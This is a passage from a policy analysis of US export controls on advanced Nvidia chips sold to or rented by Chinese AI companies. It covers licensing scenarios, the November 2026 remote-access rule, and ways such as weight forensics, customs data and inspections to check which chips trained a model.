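| It buys a smuggled rack in China | Whoever sent the rack to China, and whoever resold it there | In violation if it knew |
| It rents chips in Thailand from a foreign owner | Nobody, if the owner obtained them lawfully | No violation |
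| Its subsidiary abroad buys chips | The seller, as BIS interprets the rules | In violation if it knew the sale needed a licence and had none |
| It unknowingly rents diverted chips | Whoever diverted them | No violation while it doesn't know |

Suppose a Malaysian dealer buys a GB300 rack and ships it to Shanghai, where a reseller sells it to an AI lab. The dealer has re-exported a controlled item to China without a licence. The reseller has made an unlicensed in-country transfer, even though Chinese law allows the sale. The company that sold the rack to the dealer has probably done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect the rack to go to China.

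The lab would struggle to claim that it didn't know, because US officials had said publicly that they weren't allowing Blackwell sales to China. A buyer in Shanghai would have had strong reason to suspect smuggling. If the official who spoke to Reuters in February was right that DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly broke the rules, though not necessarily DeepSeek.

**Chips rented in Thailand.** In this scenario, a Thai company with no Chinese parent buys the chips lawfully, keeps them in its own data centre and rents them to a Chinese lab. Before November 2026, neither the company nor the lab needed a licence for the lab to use the chips remotely.

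Military uses were an exception. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. DePue's finding contains no evidence of that.

Kratsios's post said that Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers and "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, which are legally different. The supplier needed a licence if Moonshot acquired the servers, wherever they were, but there may have been no violation if Moonshot only accessed GB300s in Thailand.

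**Chips bought by a subsidiary abroad.** Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys B200 servers and installs them in Malaysia. The seller needs a licence even though the chips never enter China, because the buyer's parent company is based there. If the seller ships without one, it breaks the rules. The subsidiary and its parent also break them if they knew the sale needed a licence and didn't have one.

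If the subsidiary rents the same servers from a Malaysian owner, the case is the same as the one in Thailand. Engineers in China could use the same chips for the same work whether the subsidiary bought or rented the servers, but only the purchase would have required a licence.

A company could hide its Chinese ownership to buy chips without a licence, then rent them out from a site in Malaysia to a customer who doesn't know about the violation. The company would be responsible for the unlicensed export. BIS could also fine the seller, although it would probably take the deception into account. The customer hasn't shipped or received a chip, and General Prohibition Ten doesn't cover customers who don't know about the violation.

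The customer's position could change if it learned of an export violation and kept using the chips. BIS might infer that the customer knew from a price far above the market rate, or from an operator's refusal to say where its machines came from. Ignorance is much more plausible for a customer renting chips in Malaysia than in China, where any Blackwell data-centre chip should raise suspicion.

The location of the chips therefore matters most. If they were in China, it's hard to explain that without someone having broken the rules. If they were abroad, an investigator would need to know who owned them and how the owner got them.

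### Sales to Chinese companies abroad

The rule on foreign subsidiaries dates from 17 November 2023, but for about a year many exporters were unsure whether it still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explains why.

In 2023 BIS required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company, anywhere in the world, that had its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China. The same applied to companies from Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the EAR and made it part of a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

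Exporters could read that announcement to mean either that the whole provision had lapsed, including the older requirement now inside it, or that only the new worldwide requirements had. In the guidance, BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied and told exporters to "continue to seek BIS licenses" for these sales.

*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials worried Chinese companies had used the gap to buy Blackwell servers legally through foreign subsidiaries. It gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have done so. If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, any such purchases were illegal without a licence. But officials' doubts would help a seller argue that it had misunderstood the rules in good faith. That would make a criminal case much harder and might reduce a fine.

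BIS also told "bona fide operators of data centers" that, until further notice, the guidance didn't require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Greenberg Traurig calls it a "limited temporary reprieve" and notes that BIS pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean BIS intends to investigate past sales. Baker McKenzie, in its heading on the subject, questions whether this is a "Safe Harbor".

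BIS didn't define "bona fide operator." A Malaysian cloud company that had bought chips openly would have a good claim to be one, and a better claim than a subsidiary that a Chinese AI company had set up to get around the rules. In either case, the reprieve covers continued use and doesn't excuse the original sale.

### Why remote access was different

Export law developed to control things people send across borders, such as equipment, software and technical documents. When a customer in Shenzhen rents a GPU in Johor, the GPU stays in Johor while data and results travel over the network. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

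BIS treated software similarly. As Wiley explains, a company could let foreigners use software on its American server without exporting it, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This distinction was reasonable when people used cloud computing mostly for ordinary office work. It became a serious gap once companies could train a frontier model on rented chips, because renting gives the customer almost all the benefits of owning them, although the owner or the owner's government can cut off access.

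Just before the November rule, the investor Stephen Wu said that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it" (China Money Network). This is right about renting chips, but it leaves out the rule on foreign subsidiaries, under which the nationality of the buyer's parent company matters wherever the chip is shipped.

Wiley says that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access before November 2026. The government may judge some past arrangements more strictly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The conclusion that nobody broke the rules in the Thai case therefore follows BIS's long-standing position, but BIS or a court could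 still dispute it.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS changed how it treats rented chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and says it is meant to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments.

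A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule applies anywhere outside the United States. BIS will decide applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which matters for companies such as ByteDance.

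The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after receiving its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. The duty falls mainly on suppliers and data centres because BIS can reach them more easily than it can reach a customer in China.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. With Nvidia's approximate 16-bit ratings, the limit works out as follows:

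```
GB200:  2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP    12,000,000 / 40,000 = 300 chips
H100:     990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP    12,000,000 / 15,840 = about 760 chips
```

Three hundred GB200s would fill just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DePue's best estimates for the five training runs range from 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, all above the limit. But a Chinese company could rent a Blackwell system below the limit and give a new model a Blackwell fingerprint without anyone breaking the rule.

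Operators can't avoid the limit just by spreading the work over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources and work as a unit. Suppliers also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

A separate part of the rule targets smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Previously, a Malaysian dealer without a Chinese or other D:5 parent could usually buy Blackwell chips without anyone applying for a licence. BIS can now examine such a sale before the chips leave.

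The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and limits how some foreign chip designers can have advanced chips made. Neither change affects how the six models should be judged.

### Why the dates matter

All six models, including the latest, Kimi K3.1-Pro, were available before the rule took effect. The new requirement can't turn earlier rentals into violations, though BIS can still pursue violations of the rules that applied at the time.

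| Period | Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Rental from a foreign owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | Licence required | No licence required |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence required according to BIS, but exporters were unsure | No licence required |
| June to 18 November 2026 | Licence required, as BIS had confirmed | No licence required |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence required | Data centre or supplier needs a licence above the limit |

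The rental column leaves out the exception for weapons and military intelligence. It applies only if the owner obtained the chips lawfully in a country where doing so required no licence.

DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot probably began training their first Blackwell models by May 2026, while it was still unclear how the rules applied to subsidiaries. Ant Group may have started training Ling-3.1-flash after BIS clarified this, but whether a sale broke the rules depends on when the seller supplied the chips, which could have been much earlier.

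BIS gave data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Some of the data centres behind the six models may therefore need to apply now, even if nobody involved in training the models did anything wrong.

The rule could seriously affect the companies' next models. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Another said start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from their Chinese rivals instead. Tencent said reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans.

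### The Senate hearing and the bills in Congress

Huang made his admission about smuggling to a Senate committee on 3 December, ten days after returning to his job. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026) treats smuggling and remote access as the two main issues raised by his testimony. Nanos and colleagues compare the hearing with earlier ones at which Congress publicly confronted large technology companies, and say it was the first such hearing for a semiconductor company.

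Huang's admission doesn't establish that Nvidia violated the EAR. For charges that require knowledge, investigators would have to show what Nvidia knew about a particular sale, and Huang had told House lawmakers that the company was unaware of chips ending up in China. But the admission will make it harder for Nvidia to justify overlooking warning signs in future sales.

House Democrats are separately seeking records about an investigation in Singapore into chip diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that they want to know whether US officials mishandled the case.

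No congressional hearing or official inquiry appears to have cited DePue's report by 6 December. That isn't surprising, since lawmakers have mostly asked where chips went and who sold them. The report also came out only three weeks before the Senate hearing, and senators already had many questions about the Huang affair.

Two bills could change the rules further. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to restricted technology. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl, but it had not become law by early December.

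RASA would still matter now that BIS has issued its own rule. The November rule restricts remote access indirectly, by requiring licences for chips that leave the United States or change users abroad. It doesn't cover a Chinese company that uses chips in an American data centre, because nobody exports anything. RASA would give BIS authority over remote access itself, so BIS could regulate that use too. A law would also be harder for a later administration to reverse than a rule.

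The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, as Stanciuc explains. It would not directly affect access to Blackwell, but it could make alternatives harder for China to produce.

### China's own limits

Chinese companies also face restrictions from their own government, which wants them to use domestic chips. These restrictions have little to do with whether anyone violated the EAR. According to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues, the Chinese government withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter mainland China from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had received some US licences.

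The US licences also had conditions. Under the January rule, published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS was therefore trying to control remote access to chips it allowed into China, ten months before it did the same for data centres elsewhere.

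Before November, Chinese companies could avoid both China's import restrictions and the US licence requirement by renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia. This made renting attractive even to companies that could have found smuggled chips in China.

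## Weight forensics as a way to check export controls

Weight forensics means examining a model's published weights to learn how its developer made it. To check export controls this way, an analyst has to work out which chips the developer used without the developer's cooperation. An enforcement agency such as BIS would also want to know how many chips there were, where they were located, who owned them and when the developer used them, but the weights are much less help with those questions.

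### What an agency can learn from weights

The type of chip is the easiest fact to establish. Each Blackwell layout matches two products, but this hardly matters for enforcement because all four Blackwell chips need a licence. This ambiguity matters more for Hopper, because the H100 and H800 share a layout but were once under different licence rules.

Weights contain no count of chips, and Unemployment Labs gives wide ranges for the training runs. Even so, a rough estimate can be enough to compare with a legal limit, such as the November 2026 rule's of about 300 GB200s. The low ends of DePue's ranges for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Ling-3.1-flash (750, 1,000 and 400 chips) are all above that. The comparison assumes that Blackwell chips did the training and worked as a single unit.

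The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them, but the developer identifies itself by publishing the model. Knowing the developer has become more useful since November, because the new rule depends partly on whom a data centre serves. To enforce it, BIS has to connect chips to customers, and a fingerprint shows which type of chip a customer used.

The fingerprint can only narrow down when a developer set a model's starting values, which must have been after the chip became available and before the model was released. For Kimi K3, that leaves roughly a year and a half, from early 2025 to mid-2026. This could make compliance hard to check in 2027, when a newly released model might have starting values from before the rule took effect.

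BIS could learn more from a fingerprint than outsiders can, because it knows which licences it has issued. Suppose a Chinese company releases a large model with a Blackwell fingerprint in late 2027, and BIS has not licensed any data centre to serve that company. The company might have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in an unlicensed data centre abroad. It might also have stayed below the limit, used a data centre in the United States, or reused old weights. The last three would not violate the rule, so the fingerprint would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

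### Disclosures and job postings

The easiest evidence to get is a developer's own statement of which chips it used, but many developers don't give one. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports an automated search of the documentation, code pages and linked papers of the most popular models on Hugging Face. The search found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%) and no sign of any training chip for at least another 40%.

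Even the signs of training hardware are often too vague for checking export controls. The program counts a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware. But CUDA runs on Hopper, Blackwell and gaming cards, and code written for CUDA doesn't prove that the developer trained the model with it. The share of models whose developers name the exact chip is therefore probably well below 60%. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database gives training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models, according to the Hugging Face study.

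Disclosures also depend on honesty, and a company that has violated export controls is unlikely to admit it. DePue's method is useful because it works even if the developer won't say which chips it used.

Job postings can reveal a company's plans before a model exists, while analysts can look for a fingerprint only after the model is released. In its study of 1,604 Chinese postings, Epoch AI calls the chips named in some ByteDance advertisements a "smoking gun" for the company's interest in other kinds of computing hardware. The advertisements are evidence only of interest, because Epoch AI notes that judging how much a company depends on a chip would require knowing how much computing power the company has and how it uses that power.

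### Customs data

Unlike weights, customs records can show the quantities shipped and the countries involved. However, two countries' records can disagree for innocent reasons, so the analyst still has to explain any mismatch.

The public figures also leave out chips that a Malaysian company buys and rents remotely to Chinese customers, which is one of the main routes to Blackwell. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China, but they share the details only with subscribers to their firm's data service. This gives them a commercial interest in the subject, although anyone can look up the trade statistics.

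Customs data also rarely identify the final user. A record of expensive servers entering China from Malaysia doesn't show whether DeepSeek, a bank or a university received them. A fingerprint identifies the user but not the shipment, so investigators would learn more by combining it with customs data.

### Location checks and inspections

A chip with a built-in location check would answer coded messages from a server in a known place. The time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be, since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

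```
maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2
```

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore and would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow response is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network delays can also cause it.

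Such a check would work only if nobody could copy the chip's secret key to another machine and the owner kept the chip connected. It would help against smuggling, because a chip that was supposed to be in Malaysia would attract attention if it stopped responding. It would not expose remote access, because a chip in Johor would pass whether its user was in Johor or in Shenzhen.

Inspections provide the most complete information. Inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers and ask to see rental contracts. But they need staff, travel and permission to enter, and permission would be hardest to get in China. They also see a site only on the day they visit, so unless the operator has kept good records, they may not be able to tell which model its machines were training six months earlier.

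| Evidence | Chip type | Quantity | Place | User | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Usually, if a trace survives | Rough estimate | No | Yes | Works only on some open-weight models |
| Developer's disclosure | If stated | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Depends on honesty |
| Job postings | Chips of interest | No | Rarely | Yes | Plans may not lead to use |
| Customs data | Only hints from prices | Yes | Country | Rarely | Ordinary servers and rentals blur the picture |
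| Location check | Yes | Chips that answer | Approximate | No | Chip makers must build it in |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Staff, travel and consent |

An agency could afford the computing needed to find a fingerprint, and would spend more on the engineers who work out how each company sets up its models. In rows that training left untouched, about 66 numbers per guess are enough to recognize the right seed and layout. Testing six trillion guesses would then take about 400 trillion random numbers, which a GPU generating 100 billion per second could produce in a little over an hour. If only faint traces remain in trained weights, at a correlation of 0.005, the same search would take about 43,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $170,000 at $4 per hour.

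### Tracing a model's descent

Outsiders had tried to identify a Chinese model's hardware from public material before DePue. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued that Tencent had used Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip then legal to sell to China, for its Hunyuan-Large model. They took this as a sign that hardware controls were becoming less effective.

Other researchers use a model's weights to work out where those weights came from, which affects how to read a hardware fingerprint. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of Alibaba's Qwen models in Nvidia's Nemotron family. Nvidia built some Nemotron models on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on weights of its own.

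One analysis used a tool from the network company Cisco that combines five measurements of a model's weights into a similarity score. It compared each Nemotron model with the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9% of these neighbours when Nvidia had started from Qwen weights, 11.9% when it had started from its own and none when it had started from Llama. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the whole catalogue. A separate method that compares how models respond to fixed inputs put the three groups in the same order.

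The differences are clear for groups of models but too small to establish the ancestry of a single one. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of descent, not proof, because models can also resemble each other when they share designs, training data or teacher models.

A hardware fingerprint can mislead export-control checks because a company can inherit it along with someone else's weights. In the larger catalogue that Chang and colleagues used for the second method, 36 of 46 Nemotron models descend from Qwen or Llama. Any traces in those original weights would come from Alibaba's or Meta's chips, even though Nvidia published the models. A Chinese start-up that adapted Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra could likewise release a model with a GB200 fingerprint without ever using a GB200.

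An agency would therefore have to check whether a model was built from another model's weights before drawing any conclusion about its publisher. This is easy for Kimi K3, since no earlier open-weight model was large enough to supply all its weights. The check would also be worth doing for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, and an analyst could start by comparing their seeds and trained weights with those of older Blackwell models.

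### Reading the training data and the serving chips

DePue looks for what training left unchanged in a model's weights, while researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison estimate what mixture of data a developer used by examining what training changed. Sina's *威斯康星大学：AI模型的"训练食谱"藏在权重里，不告诉你也能猜到* (2026) ("University of Wisconsin: an AI model's 'training recipe' is hidden in its weights, and can be guessed without being told") explains their method, WARP.

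WARP needs the weights from before and after a round of further training. It blends the two in different proportions to create 15 in-between models, which stand in for the stages of training that the developer didn't publish. At each stage, it tests sample texts from every category of data:

```
blend = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after
d     = weights after − blend
score = −g · d / |d|
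```

Here α runs from near 0 to near 1, and −g is the direction in which training on the sample would move the weights. A high score means training on the sample would push the model towards its final state, which suggests the developer used a lot of similar data. A small neural network, trained on models with known data mixtures, then converts the scores into percentages.

In its best version, WARP's estimates for the language model BERT were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category, compared with 6.3 for the best existing method. For GPT-2 Small, the errors were 10.4 and 14.1 points. Both are tiny, old models, and the researchers trained each version on only 5,000 texts. Even if the method worked on frontier models, it would not improve DePue's chip estimates much, because those depend on the total number of tokens and WARP estimates only each category's share.

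Analysts can also learn about hardware from a model's answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With four significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the resulting differences can grow until they affect the text. According to the Hugging Face study, these differences can be large enough to identify the chips that serve a model to its users.

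This could extend hardware checks to closed models, because an analyst needs only the model's answers. But it checks the chips that run the finished model, which may differ from those that trained it. For example, DeepSeek reportedly serves V4 on Huawei chips, although both V4 models have Blackwell fingerprints.

None of these methods identifies an individual chip. An October 2026 project distinguishes individual GPUs by their arithmetic, but it requires access to the running chip. An inspector might use something like it to confirm that a machine is the one listed in the paperwork. It doesn't work on downloaded weights, so it wouldn't connect Kimi K3 to a particular rack.

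### How long the method will last

DePue's method works only on models with public weights, and only some software leaves the trace it detects. The first limit is less serious for US export controls because Chinese companies have published many of their best models. The bigger question is how those companies will respond now that they know about the method.

A developer that knows of the method can keep its future models from carrying a readable trace. DeepSeek left hundreds of rows of starting values intact in V4-Flash, perhaps because it didn't know that anyone could read them. Large developers have had reason to know about the method since 12 November.

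The method will remain useful for a while. Developers had already set the starting values of any model in training when DePue published, and some of those models may not come out until spring 2027. Later versions built on the same weights may carry the trace even longer. The six models will also remain available for study, because even if a company replaces the files on its own page, other people have already downloaded copies.

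As developers adapt, analysts will also have to interpret missing fingerprints differently. Suppose that analysts can find a fingerprint in 60% of models today, whichever chips the developers used. A missing fingerprint is then no evidence about the hardware. If half of the developers that use Blackwell start hiding it and nobody else changes anything, analysts will find fingerprints in only 30% of Blackwell models. Fingerprints will be missing from 70% of Blackwell models and 40% of others, so a missing fingerprint will raise the odds of Blackwell by a factor of 1.75. That is too little to accuse anyone, and it shrinks if developers with legal chips also change their software.

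A Hopper reading will also become less reassuring, since a Chinese company using Blackwell would now benefit from faking one. The company would have no obvious reason to fake a Blackwell reading, so that should remain good evidence.

### The effect on openness

Because outsiders can examine only published weights, the method gives developers who want to hide which chips they used a reason to stop releasing weights. Outside researchers could then no longer study those models for any purpose, including safety.

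Weight forensics probably won't decide whether a company publishes its models. Open release brings users and attention, and a developer that wants to conceal its chips would lose much less by changing its practice than by giving those up. Companies are more likely to disclose less about training. DeepSeek, for example, published detailed training settings for V4, and its report included the token counts outsiders needed to estimate its computing power. A cautious lawyer might now advise leaving such details out.

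The method could also make honest disclosure more valuable. Readers normally have to take a developer's word for which chips it used. If the developer also published its seed and setup code, anyone could check the claim against the weights with a single guess instead of trillions. The check would catch careless misstatements, but not a developer that had prepared its weights to deceive. It also couldn't confirm every detail, since a company that used H100s could still claim H800s.

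Policy researchers seem to have written little about using DePue's method for enforcement, but related proposals predate his report. The Hugging Face study recommends that developers routinely document the hardware they use to train and run their models. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers could require a "model bill of materials", a list of the components that went into a model, and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk.

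Such a requirement would work best for companies that want to sell to cautious customers, since they would gain from passing the check. A company that trained its model on smuggled chips would have no reason to take part. If many developers took part, its silence might start to look suspicious, but for now silence is too common to be much evidence of smuggling.
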